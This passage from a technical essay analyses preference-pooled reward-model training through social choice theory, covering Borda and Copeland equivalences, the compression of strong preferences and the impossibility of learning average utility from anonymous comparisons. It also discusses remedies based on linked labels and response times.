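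Giving doctors extra votes breaks the axiom, because a doctor who swaps ballots with a lay voter remains a doctor, and the result can change. A weaker condition requires only that the result stay the same when voters swap qualifications along with ballots. It forbids favouring a doctor by name but permits favouring doctors as a class, or the rich, or the citizens of one country, so it is a poor guarantee of equal treatment. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, allow that different stakeholders' preferences may warrant different importance at different stages of development, and they want the weights to come from a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advice. Such a council could use an anonymous voting rule to choose weights that break anonymity.

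### Labels without links

A secret ballot guarantees an anonymous rule only when combined with an electoral roll. The secret ballot prevents those who count the votes from telling who cast which one, and the roll limits each voter to one ballot. Pooled training usually has no equivalent of the roll. It treats all labels alike, so a person who gives more labels has more influence.

Suppose the first person, who prefers B, gives ten times as many labels comparing A and B as each of the other two people. The logistic model predicts that 19% of the pooled labels will favour A. If the first and third people swap preferences, so that the person giving the most labels now has the +5, the figure rises to 85%. Pooled training therefore breaks the axiom here, even though the procedure never refers to anyone by name.

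If labels from the same annotator aren't linked, nobody can check for this imbalance afterwards. In Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, a few of the 115 annotators may have supplied most of the comparisons.

Anonymous data also limit which anonymous rules a developer can use. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey need only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Social choice theorists call such voting rules C2 rules, which include Borda count and ranked pairs but not instant runoff. In the example with 23 voters, running the runoff requires knowing which option the six supporters of C rank second, and pairwise shares do not determine this in general. Two voters with the rankings ABC and CBA split evenly on every pair, and so do two voters with BAC and CAB, but a voter ranks B first only in the second case. A ranked ballot supplies the missing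 information because it keeps each voter's judgments together.

The loss is more serious for equal-weight utilitarianism, because two populations can produce identical pooled labels even when the option with the higher total utility differs between them. The rule doesn't depend on who anyone is, but applying it generally requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

### Equal shares of the labels

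Equal label weights make pooled training an anonymous rule. On each comparison, the pooled share of labels for A is the average of everyone's probability of picking A, and swapping preferences between people does not change that average. But this rule may not maximise total utility. In the three-person example, the first two people each pick A 12% of the time and the third picks it 99% of the time. The average is 41%, so the pooled labels favour B even though A has the higher total utility.

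A developer who wants pooled training to follow the sum must therefore give the third person more of the labels. A gets a majority of the labels only if the third person supplies more than 44% of them. To match a model that uses the average parameter, which picks A 58% of the time, the third person must supply 53%. On a comparison with half as much of the feature at stake, the differences shrink to −1, −1 and +2.5, and the share needed to match that model falls to 42%. The shares must vary between comparisons, and to work them out the developer has to estimate each person's utilities, which takes linked data. The whole procedure can still be anonymous, because after a swap the extra labels would come from whoever held the +5.

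Equal label weights are also hard to achieve in practice, because it is not enough for annotators to supply the same total number of labels. If one annotator labels 500 medical comparisons and another labels 500 programming comparisons, each has all the influence in one field and none in the other. When each comparison goes to a single annotator, that person supplies all of its labels, so the shares can be equal only on average, if the developer assigns the comparisons at random.

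Equal shares also don't help anyone outside the pool, whose label weight is zero on every comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly observe that anonymous training already fixes people's weights implicitly, through who enters the labelling pool. A rule is anonymous only with respect to a particular list of people, which may not include those who will live with the model's decisions.

### Pseudonyms and privacy

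A developer can link labels without naming anyone by giving each annotator a random code and storing it with every label. The dataset is no longer anonymous in the sense used here, even if nobody can tell who annotator 0417 is. The codes are enough to fit a separate parameter for each person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with the Community Alignment data. A developer who then adds up the fitted utilities with equal weights is following an anonymous rule, because reshuffling the codes does not change the total. Annotators who give more labels get a more precise estimate but no larger welfare weight, apart from the effect of any penalty on large parameters. Linked data make equal treatment possible but do not ensure it, since a developer could also use the codes to count annotator 0417 three times.

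Privacy is a separate matter because it depends on what other people can learn about an annotator. A roll-call vote counts each member's vote equally, but everyone can see how each member voted. A dataset with no codes can still expose an annotator who mentioned their employer and home town in a conversation with the model.

Linking an annotator's judgments reduces their privacy. A single choice between two patients reveals very little, but several hundred moral judgments under one code may be enough for an acquaintance to recognise who made them, and the acquaintance would then know all of that person's other judgments too. A developer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the codes, or by publishing only the average parameter after fitting. Deleting the codes before training protects annotators better, but then neither the developer nor an outside auditor can find out how much each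 person's preferences counted.

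## What pooled training does as a voting rule

If nobody can tell which labels came from the same person, each comparison contributes one number to training: the share of its labels that favour A. Call this share μ. If person n supplies a share λ_n of the labels and has a utility difference of u_n, then with enough labels

μ = λ_1 s(u_1) + … + λ_N s(u_N).

Researchers have described what pooled training does with these shares in two ways. If each response can have its own score, the scores rank responses by Borda count. If utilities are linear in a fixed list of features, the trained model gives each person the same welfare as a procedure that answers every question by copying a randomly chosen labeller. Both descriptions follow from the condition that holds when training has minimized the loss.

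### What has to balance at the end of training

A model that scores A higher than B by d predicts that a share s(d) of the labels will favour A. If the actual share is μ, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to d is s(d) − μ. When A and B are the only pair compared, training therefore moves d to the value where s(d) = μ.

Usually one parameter affects many comparisons, and no setting matches all of their shares. Training then ends where, for each parameter, the weighted average of the errors s(d) − μ across all comparisons is zero. Each error's weight is the amount d changes when the parameter rises by one. The implications for voting depend on what the parameters are.

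### A separate score for every response

Suppose that every response y to a prompt has its own score r(y), which training can move without moving any other, and that annotators label pairs of responses drawn independently from some distribution D. This is an idealisation, since a real reward model shares its parameters between responses and sees only a small sample of labels. Raising r(y) by one raises y's lead over every opponent by one, so the errors on y's comparisons must average to zero:

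average of s( r(y) − r(z) ) = average of μ(y, z),

where z is an opponent drawn from D and μ(y, z) is the share of labels that favour y over z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the probability that y beats a random opponent. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which is the theorem as Halpern and colleagues state it. Ranking by this score agrees with the traditional points count when D samples all responses equally, because an option's points on a ballot are its pairwise wins there.

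The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo, and to Bradley and Terry, who independently rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the ranking result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). It is now a standard observation, and An and Du's *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Borda as the main example of a voting rule that developers adopt unintentionally.

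Among the 23 voters from the discussion of anonymous rules, C wins the Borda count, although B beats C by 13 votes to 10. If each voter labels every pair once, according to their ranking, C's fitted score is about 0.06 higher than B's. The model therefore predicts that 51% of labels favour C over B, when only 43% do. C leads because it does well against A (15 to 8), and a single score per response cannot represent a response doing well against one opponent and badly against another.

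The proof depends on the independent draws. If a developer mostly compares good responses with other good ones, a response can have a lower win rate than another and still get a higher score, because it faced stronger opponents. The result can also fail when the reward is restricted. If the reward is a linear function of length alone, a medium-length response can never come first, whatever its Borda score.

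Reinforcement learning then reweights the starting model's responses by factors of exp(r/β), which also follow the Borda order. The most likely response may still be one that the starting model strongly favoured. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the same for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and note that a related method, identity preference optimisation, has the Borda score as its stated objective.

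Borda rewards wide acceptance more than intense support, so it favours a response that most people can live with over one that some people love and others hate. That may be what a developer wants from a model that serves everybody. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones.

### Copying a random labeller

A linear model has one parameter per feature, and raising it by one changes d by the difference in that feature, which is an entry of α. The errors balance when

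average of α × s(α · θ) = average of α × μ.

Subtracting half the average of α from both sides turns the left-hand side into the model's impact:

ψ(θ) = average of α × ( μ − ½ ).

Suppose a procedure draws one labeller for each question, in proportion to the label weights, and answers as that person would. It picks A with probability μ, so its impact is the right-hand side. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that each person is as well off under the trained model as under this procedure, because welfare depends only on impact.

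The result requires the mix of questions to be the same in training and in use. It holds even if people don't follow the logistic model, so it also covers careless labels. The Borda theorem is closely related. If each feature marks the presence of one response, the totals the fit must match are the responses' win rates.

The match holds in total but not on each question. Suppose the three people with utility differences of −2, −2 and +5 label two questions equally often, and the second question has half as much of the feature at stake as the first. A random labeller picks A 41.1% of the time on the first question and 48.7% on the second. A model with one parameter can't reproduce both numbers. The best fit is θ = −0.31, which gives 42.3% and 46.2%. The first question has twice as much at stake, so its error counts double and the two errors cancel. Each person therefore gets exactly the same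 total welfare as under the random labeller.

On the larger question alone, that welfare is +0.18 for each of the first two people and −0.45 for the third, an average of −0.03. The utilitarian benchmark is +0.17, and deciding by coin flip would give zero. If annotators always picked the option they favour, the procedure would amount to letting one randomly chosen person decide each question. Theorists call this random dictatorship when the label weights are the same on every question. Its main attraction is that it is strategyproof.

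The identity describes a model that answers with the fitted probabilities, but reinforcement learning can produce different ones. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, a penalty strength of β = 1 reproduces the labellers' 41% for A, while β = 0.1 lowers the probability of A to 2.6%. Weakening the penalty therefore moves the model away from answering like a randomly chosen labeller and towards always giving the answer with the higher score, even if that answer has only a slight lead in the pooled labels.

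### How the logistic curve compresses strong preferences

In the three-person example, equal label weights give a pooled share of 41.1%, so the fitted difference is log(0.411/0.589) = −0.36. The mean utility difference is +0.33, so pooling reverses the sign. This happens because the third person already picks A almost every time, so a stronger preference can barely raise the pooled share. If their +5 became +10, the mean would rise from 0.33 to 2, but the pooled share would rise only from 41.1% to 41.3%.

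Near zero the curve is almost straight, and there the problem nearly disappears. For small u,

s(u) ≈ ½ + u/4 − u³/48.

With equal label weights, the fitted difference d satisfies s(d) = mean of s(u). Put the approximation into both sides, cancel the halves and multiply by 4. With m for the mean of u, this gives

d − d³/12 ≈ m − (mean of u³)/12.

Since d is close to m when preferences are weak, m³ can stand in for d³:

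d ≈ m − ( mean of u³ − m³ ) / 12.

Halving everyone's utility differences halves the mean but divides the correction by eight. Pooled training is therefore nearly utilitarian when preferences are weak. The table shrinks the three people's preferences in steps:

| Utility differences | Mean | Pooled share for A | Fitted difference | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −0.2, +0.5 | +0.033 | 50.8% | +0.030 | +0.030 |
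| −0.6, −0.6, +1.5 | +0.100 | 50.9% | +0.035 | +0.018 |
| −1, −1, +2.5 | +0.167 | 48.7% | −0.051 | −0.211 |
| −2, −2, +5 | +0.333 | 41.1% | −0.362 | −2.691 |

The fit favours the right option until preferences reach about 40% of their original size. The approximation is accurate in the first row, but in the last row it overestimates the error more than fourfold.

Rewriting the correction shows which options lose from pooling. If V is the variance of people's utility differences and κ is the average cubed deviation from their mean, then

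d ≈ m (1 − V/4) − κ/12.

Disagreement by itself pulls the fitted difference towards zero. The sign can reverse only if people's preferences are spread unevenly around the mean. This holds exactly, even for strong preferences. When a few people want A much more than the rest oppose it, κ is positive and pooling understates the case for A. When a few people strongly oppose A, κ is negative and pooling overstates the case for A.

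In an example from Shirali and colleagues, nine people in ten slightly prefer one response to another, by 0.5, while the tenth finds it offensive and rates it 10.5 lower than the other. On average the offensive response rates 0.6 lower, yet 56% of pooled labels favour it. That share would stay the same if the tenth person's dislike were a hundred times stronger.

How much this matters depends on how strong preferences are in real data. The repeat tests described earlier give a rough estimate of the typical utility difference, about 1.4 for chat responses and 3.3 for kidney patients. The curve is still fairly steep at 1.4, but at 3.3 the person picks their favourite 96% of the time. Pooling should therefore distort a typical chat comparison less than a typical kidney decision. The two kidney respondents in the earlier examples have milder preferences, with utility differences between −1.6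 and +1.4 in the two kinds of case. A pooled fit to their labels treats one year of waiting as worth 5.1 years of life, compared with 5.0 for the average of their parameters.

Compression also usefully caps the extra influence that fitted utilities give to people who merely answer carefully. But it caps it equally for people whose stakes really are enormous, and anonymous labels don't distinguish the two groups.

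### A response nobody wants can decide the winner

Shirali and colleagues also show that the fitted ranking of two responses can depend on how often a third one appears. They take two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest mean. It wins only 50.2% of the labels in a direct comparison with response 1, because both types feel so strongly that their choices nearly cancel. Response 3 is nobody's favourite, but it can change how the other two rank, since response 1 beats it 57.5% of the time and response 2 beats it only 52.0%. Response 2 has the higher Borda score when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, and response 1 has the higher score above that share. More labels would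 not prevent this reversal, because these are the scores with unlimited data.

Pooled training has the odd property that careful annotators can lead it to a worse answer than careless ones. If the same people chose half as consistently, with every utility difference halved inside the logistic curve, response 2, the better answer, would overtake response 1 under equal sampling. The small-utility approximation explains this, because less of each strong preference would fall on the flat part of the curve.

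The responses being compared are usually sampled from the language model itself, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues discuss such paraphrases as clones, near-identical options that voting theorists add to an election to test a rule. If a model starts to produce response 3 in two wordings, each as often as the original, its share doubles from 2% to 4% and the other two responses swap places in the ranking, even though the average utility of each response is unchanged. Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but paraphrases are harder because someone has to decide when two of them are the same answer.

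### Medium-length summaries

The example that best fits Borda's reputation for blandness is about summary length. There are three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries (utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long), another strongly prefers short ones (4, 1 and 0), and the third slightly prefers medium ones (0, 1 and 0). Short and long summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1.

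The medium summary nevertheless comes first under pooled training. Against a short summary, it gets 73.1% of the labels from the first type, 4.7% from the second and 73.1% from the third, or 50.3% on average. It also averages 50.3% against a long summary. Its fitted score is only 0.013 higher than the scores of the other two, and it would be lower than both if the third type valued medium length at 0.9 instead of 1.

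Which response comes first in this example therefore depends on finely chosen numbers, but the loss of information is less sensitive to them. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, training on the true averages would give short and long summaries 37% each and medium ones 26%, while pooled training gives all three about a third. With a much weaker penalty, β = 0.01, the tiny lead of medium summaries under pooled training becomes large, and they are 3.6 times as likely as short ones.

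Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, whose favourites lay at −10, 0 and +10 on a circular scale. Average utility was highest near −10 and +10, but DPO favoured responses near zero. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on chatbot data relabelled for three invented user types with different length preferences. The pooled reward model matched the types' average utility on 89.6% of test comparisons, and DPO matched it on 67.4%. Training only on labels on which all three types agreed, with a loss designed for such labels, raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. In this test, pooling lowered agreement with average utility by about four percentage points, and ordinary training error lowered DPO's agreement by far more.

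### The electric-vehicle question

Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people in the United States how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with answers from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers split respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with no stated leaning (7%), and estimated each group's utility for each answer. With equal sampling, C has the highest Borda score, although each group ranks it second or third. D has the highest weighted average utility; Republicans rank it first and people with no stated leaning rank it second. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers is enough to change the Borda winner.

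The demonstration has a weakness in how it measures utility. It infers a group's utilities from how often its members chose each answer, rather than from comparisons between pairs of answers, which the survey didn't collect. A group in which 60% choose D and 10% choose A is therefore treated as one person who values D more than A by log 6, or about 1.8. This treats disagreement within a group as noise, an assumption the paper criticises developers for making about the whole population. With a single group, the two rankings would agree, so part of the gap between C and D comes from how the researchers divided respondents into groups.

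The researchers picked this question because it showed a discrepancy. They report that the Borda ranking matches the average-utility ranking for most of the surveys' questions, possibly because the parties answered so similarly. A change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. Pooling often seems to do no harm to the ranking, but the exceptions seem common enough to matter for a model that answers many kinds of question.

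### Weights set by who labels how much

The derivations so far don't require equal label weights. If person n supplies the same share λ_n of the labels on every comparison, a response's Borda score is the λ-weighted average of its win rates with each person. Pooled training therefore does compute a weighted sum across people, but it sums win rates between 0 and 1 instead of utilities.

The linear case is similar. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when people follow the logistic model, the pooled model's impact is the λ-weighted average of the impacts of N models, each trained on one person. Everyone gets the welfare they would get if each person n's model answered a share λ_n of the questions. When preferences are weak, the label weights become the welfare weights, so someone who gives twice as many labels counts twice as much.

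When preferences are strong, pooled training differs from a utilitarian sum. In the three-person example, with equal label weights, an extra unit of utility for A moves the fitted difference by 0.145 if it belongs to one of the first two people and by 0.009 if it belongs to the third. In a utilitarian sum with equal weights, it would move the difference by 0.333 for each person. The third person, who cares most, has about a sixteenth as much influence at the margin as each of the others.

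Average label counts give a first estimate of the implicit weights in practice. The 115 annotators of Anthropic's HH dataset supplied about 1,470 comparisons each, so each holds 0.9% of the weight on average. In Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators, the average is 0.03%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also work out how welfare changes when a developer adds a few more labels from one person on one question. The effect is proportional to the gap between that person's probability of picking A and the model's. The gap is −0.29 for each of the first two people and +0.58 for the third, so more labels from the third would raise total welfare. At the end of pooled training, these effects always average to zero across the training labels, but with the best possible label weights, each effect would be zero. A loss that has stopped falling therefore doesn't show that the label weights are good.

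### Taking majority votes first

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues observe that this changes the voting rule. A response's win rate becomes the fraction of opponents it beats by majority vote. With equal sampling, pooled training then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins regardless of margin, so a 51% to 49% win counts as much as a 99% to 1% win.

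The majorities among the 23 voters form a cycle in which each option wins once, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie and the fitted scores are all equal, whereas Borda's rule selects C. If the majorities instead form a consistent ranking, widening every gap between the scores always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores fits best. The scores keep spreading until training stops or a penalty on large scores limits them.

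With small panels, the labels are still partly random, but majority voting makes narrow wins larger. If the three people with utility differences of −2, −2 and +5 each give one label and only the majority's choice is kept, the share for A drops from 41% to 22%. A panel with one member of each type in the summary example favours the medium summary over the short one 55% of the time instead of 50.3%, and the medium summary's lead in fitted score grows from 0.013 to 0.21.

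Keeping only the majority label is sensible if annotators disagree only because of mistakes, since it removes those mistakes before training. But when annotators want different things, it removes the minority's labels from the dataset, and the developer loses the only remaining evidence of how divided people were.

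## What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Even if a developer keeps every label instead of only the majority's choice, the labels show how often people disagree but not how strongly they feel. In the three-person example, with utility differences of −2, −2 and +5 and equal label weights, 41.1% of the labels favour A. In a uniform population where everybody has a utility difference of −0.36, each person also picks A 41.1% of the time. Average utility favours A in the divided population (+0.33) and B in the uniform one (−0.36). But if each label comes from a different, randomly drawn person, the developer gets a list of independent choices from either population, with 41.1% of them for A. More labels will not help, and any method that gives the right answer for one population gives the wrong answer for the other.

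### How much one share leaves open

Without a limit on how strongly people feel, the share puts no bounds on the average utility difference. Suppose 1% of people value A 100 more than B, and everyone else has a utility difference of −0.39, which keeps the overall share at 41.1%. The average is then +0.62. If the 1% value B 100 more instead, the others need a difference of −0.34 to keep the same share, and the average is −1.34. Making the 1%'s preferences stronger can move the average arbitrarily far in either direction while barely changing the share.

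A limit on the strength of preferences removes some of the ambiguity. When the average preference is exactly zero, A's share is highest if a minority opposes A as strongly as the limit allows and everyone else favours it by the same moderate amount. If A's share is above that maximum, the average must favour A.

| Largest utility difference anyone has | Shares for A that leave the better option undetermined |
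|---|---|
| 2 | 47.3% to 52.7% |
| 5 | 36.7% to 63.3% |
| 10 | 26.1% to 73.9% |

A lopsided result is therefore fairly good evidence about the average preference when preferences are mild, as they seem to be for many chat responses. But the developer needs other evidence of how strong preferences can be, because anonymous labels can't rule out a few people with very strong feelings.

### The impossibility theorem

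Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. This holds even if the method only has to beat random guessing by some fixed margin in every population, and the number of labels it uses may depend on the average utilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had proved a version for people who always pick their favourite, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to the logistic model. The result from Shirali and colleagues covers every continuous choice model.

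One of the proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by 100, and adds indifferent people until the original members make up only 1% of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. In the three-person example, A's share of the labels becomes 49.8%. With larger multiples, the share approaches 50% whether the population's average favours A or B. For any given number of labels, a large enough multiple makes the data almost the same whichever response is better, so no method can beat guessing in both cases.

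The dilution argument requires very strong preferences, but another proof, inspired by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, does not. Suppose two equally large groups pick A with probabilities 2/3 + τ and 2/3 − τ. Together they give A two thirds of the labels whatever the value of τ, but their average utility difference rises from 0.69 at τ = 0 to 1.41 at τ = 0.3. Suppose the two groups at τ = 0.3 are then combined with two more groups of the same size that each pick B two thirds of the time. The four utility differences are about +3.37, −0.55, −0.69 and −0.69. The labels split evenly, but the average utility difference is 0.36 in A's favour. Swapping A and B throughout leaves the labels unchanged and puts the average in B's favour by the same amount.

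The theorem allows people to have any utilities, whereas the linear form restricts them, which can help if the questions vary enough. On a question with half as much of the feature at stake, 48.7% of the divided population's labels favour A, compared with 45.5% of the uniform population's, so two questions are enough to tell these populations apart. Other pairs of populations would match on both questions. Aouad and colleagues cite a result from economics that the average parameter can be identified if feature differences vary continuously, but they note that the error of the best general estimators shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d the number of features. With 15 features, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as many labels. The result also requires the logistic curve to be exactly right, and it doesn't apply when each response has a feature of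 its own.

### What a second label adds

A developer who knows that two labels came from the same person can easily tell the divided and uniform populations apart. Suppose each person compares A and B several times and answers independently each time. The table adds a third population, in which three in five people have a utility difference of −2.52 and the other two in five have +2.38.

| Population | Average utility difference | Picks A once | Picks A twice in a row | Picks A three times in a row |
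|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: −2, −2, +5 | +0.33 | 41.1% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Uniform: all −0.36 | −0.36 | 41.1% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Two camps: three at −2.52, two at +2.38 | −0.56 | 41.1% | 33.8% | 30.7% |

Two labels per person are enough to distinguish the divided population from the uniform one, but not from the two camps, whose average favours B. This is because the second label measures how much people disagree, but the average also depends on whether the disagreement is lopsided.

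Shirali and colleagues use the measure of disagreement to improve DPO. Their dataset consists of pairs of comparisons, each pair labelled by one person, and they train a model to predict how often the same person favours particular responses in both. The two comparisons can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the developer then has to trust the model's prediction for the case where the comparisons are identical. In that case, taking the predicted rate at which people choose a response both times and subtracting the square of the share who choose it in a single comparison gives the variance of people's choice probabilities. This variance is 0.338 − 0.169 = 0.17 in the divided population and zero in the uniform one. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an approximate variance of utility differences, V.

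Ordinary DPO predicts a share of s(d) for A, where d is the model's utility difference. The corrected version predicts

s(d) + (α/2) s″(d) V,

where s″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO, while the derivation, a Taylor expansion around the average utility difference, suggests α = 1. In the earlier simulation with 40 responses, where ordinary DPO wrongly favoured those near zero, the corrected method with α = 1 favoured the best ones, at −10 and +10. Stronger corrections brought it closer to the optimal policy.

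The correction is less reliable when people feel strongly. With α = 1, only d = 1.66 reproduces the divided population's share, which has the right sign but is five times too large. Training that starts from d = 0 moves towards B at first and may never reach 1.66. With α = 2, training moves towards A immediately and settles at 0.70. This is consistent with the simulation, where stronger corrections worked better, but a developer who doesn't know the true average has no obvious way to choose α.

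The correction isn't possible with unlinked labels. Most practical training methods choose the model that minimises a sum of losses, one for each label. Shirali and colleagues prove that no such method can consistently estimate V from anonymous data, because with many labels the sum depends on the population only through the shares.

Asking people the same question twice has a different problem, because they may remember their first answer and repeat it. If everyone in the uniform population did this, 41.1% would pick A twice, which is even more than in the divided population. The developer would conclude that people disagree strongly when they all have the same preferences.

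### How many repeats are enough

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many times each person must compare the same two options on the same task. They consider ranking language models by average utility, as the website LM Arena does when it collects visitors' votes on pairs of answers. In its January 2024 data, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and these votes did not repeat the same comparison.

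The analysis scales every utility to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that a person picks A over B with probability s(β × utility difference). The number β is known, is the same for everyone, and equals the largest possible utility difference in the units used so far. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. The main result is that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that no method can improve on this in the worst case. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. The number of people needed grows much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/Δ².

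The lower bound generalises the example of the two camps. With d labels from each person, a developer can learn only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, where p is a person's probability of picking A. The person's utility difference between the options, log(p/(1−p)), is not a polynomial in p. So for any d, two populations can have the same d averages even though their average utilities favour different options.

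The method of estimation matters too. Finding each person's most likely utility difference within the allowed range and then averaging these estimates can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². If someone's true difference is the largest allowed, chance can make the estimate too low but never too high, and averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias.

One of the better methods uses the sums H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. If A wins W of a person's d comparisons, the method estimates their utility difference, in logistic units, as H_W − H_(d−W). On average this gives the first d terms of the series

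log( p/(1−p) ) = (p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …

so the bias is only the part of the series that is missing. Each extra repeat multiplies the bound on the bias by slightly less than s(β), which is 0.88 for β = 2 but 0.993 for β = 5. With strong preferences the repeats add up. In the three-person example the estimate doesn't favour A on average until each person has made the same comparison 39 times, mainly because the third person so rarely picks B. Nobody will answer one question 39 times independently.

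Aiyer and Shao reduce the number of comparisons a typical person must make by drawing the number of repeats at random for each person. The probability that A wins the first k comparisons is p^k, so those k answers directly estimate the corresponding term. Most people stop early, so the method gives extra weight to the later terms from the few who continue, to make up for those who stopped. In simulations, this took an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person per task, although a few people still had to make many more. The other improved methods also performed well as disagreement increased, including in a test with utilities fitted to LM Arena votes. Both tests generated the repeated answers from the logistic model, so they don't show whether real people would answer independently.

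### A label from every group

Another way to collect linked data is to ask one person of each type about every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can then recover the average from the cases in which all of them agree. The reason is that logistic probabilities multiply neatly. For the three people in the running example,

- the chance that all three pick A is 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.993 = 1.41%;
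- the chance that all three pick B is 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.007 = 0.52%.

When they agree, they both choose A with probability 1.41/(1.41 + 0.52) = 73%. This equals s(1), where 1 is the sum of their utility differences. DPO with a suitably rescaled loss, trained only on unanimous comparisons, therefore converges to the utilitarian answer.

The drawback is that the three agree only 1.9% of the time, so the method discards more than 98% of the labels. With more than three types and logistic choices, any loss that trains the policy directly, depends on the responses only through the trained and starting models' probabilities, and converges to the right answer must also ignore every comparison on which people disagree. Unanimity becomes rarer as the number of types grows. For example, ten indifferent people all give the same answer about 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues tested this loss on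 a language model and found that it beat ordinary pooled training, but their test didn't show the effect of discarding labels because they kept drawing new ones for each comparison until the simulated types agreed.

A developer can use all the labels by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data with the averages. This takes more computing and storage, and the developer must know each person's type. It seems more practical when there are only a few types and each has plenty of data.

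### Response times

People usually answer faster when they have a strong preference, so response times may provide some of the missing information without any links. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions. A person starts at zero and drifts towards the option they prefer, with random fluctuations, at a speed v equal to their utility difference. They pick A on reaching a boundary at +b, or B on reaching −b. The probability of picking A is s(2bv), which has the same form as in the logistic model, but the drift-diffusion model also predicts response times.

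Taking b = ½ puts v in the same units as the utility differences in the running example. Someone with a difference of −2 then takes, on average, 76% as long to decide as an indifferent person, and someone with +5 takes 39% as long. In the divided population, choices of A take 47% as long as an indifferent person's, and choices of B take 76%. In the uniform population, both take 99%. Decision times therefore let the developer see that A's supporters in the divided population feel more strongly, without knowing who they are.

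To estimate the average utility difference between A and B, Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B and multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time t. For quick answers the weight is roughly b/t − 1/b, so very fast choices count the most. They prove that the expected mean of these weighted choices equals the average utility difference for any distribution of preferences, and that no other smooth weighting function has this property. The developer can estimate b from the fastest responses. With linear utilities, an ordinary regression on the weighted choices recovers the average parameter, even if each anonymous person answers only once.

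The guarantee assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning the amount of evidence a person wants before choosing. The boundary plays the same role as the consistency parameter that made utilities hard to compare between people. If boundaries differ, the developer's estimate of the boundary approaches the lowest one in the population, which makes the estimated average utility wrong too. When boundaries differ between observable groups, such as tasks or annotation interfaces, a developer can estimate one for each group. The method can also subtract a constant delay before the decision begins. But reading two long chat responses probably takes much longer than deciding between them, and the reading time varies with the reader and the text, which seems a serious obstacle.

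The real data in their test come from a simpler task, in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The test measured how well anonymous subsamples recovered the direction of the average of separate fits for each participant. The pooled logistic fit came within about 6 or 7 degrees, and the version with response times came within 4 degrees for the largest subsample. This is a clear improvement, but the pooled fit was already good, and the model had only two features. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, although recording them would take very little effort.

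### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs neither links nor response times, but it assumes that people's utility differences are distributed symmetrically around their average on every comparison. If one person's utility difference between A and B is three above the average, a counterpart's must be three below it. When the average is zero, the labels split evenly, because each person is as likely to pick A as their counterpart is to pick B. Raising everyone's utility difference by the same amount raises A's share, so A gets more than half the labels exactly when its average utility is higher than B's.

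Each share is thus on the correct side of 50%, but pooled training can still go wrong when one parameter affects many comparisons. It fits the size of every share, and strong preferences compress those sizes unevenly. The sign estimator selects the model that contradicts the fewest labels, regardless of share size. With a separate score for every response, the sign estimator is the Kemeny rule from voting theory. For the 23 voters, it ranks B first, while pooled training, which follows the Borda count, ranks C first.

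In the linear case, the estimator recovers the direction of the average parameter if feature differences vary continuously and include small ones. Under some further conditions, its error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels. With many features, the error shrinks much faster than it does for the general estimators, because the method doesn't require estimating the whole distribution of preferences. The loss is hard to minimise because a small change in the parameters usually changes no comparison, so the researchers replace it with a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training.

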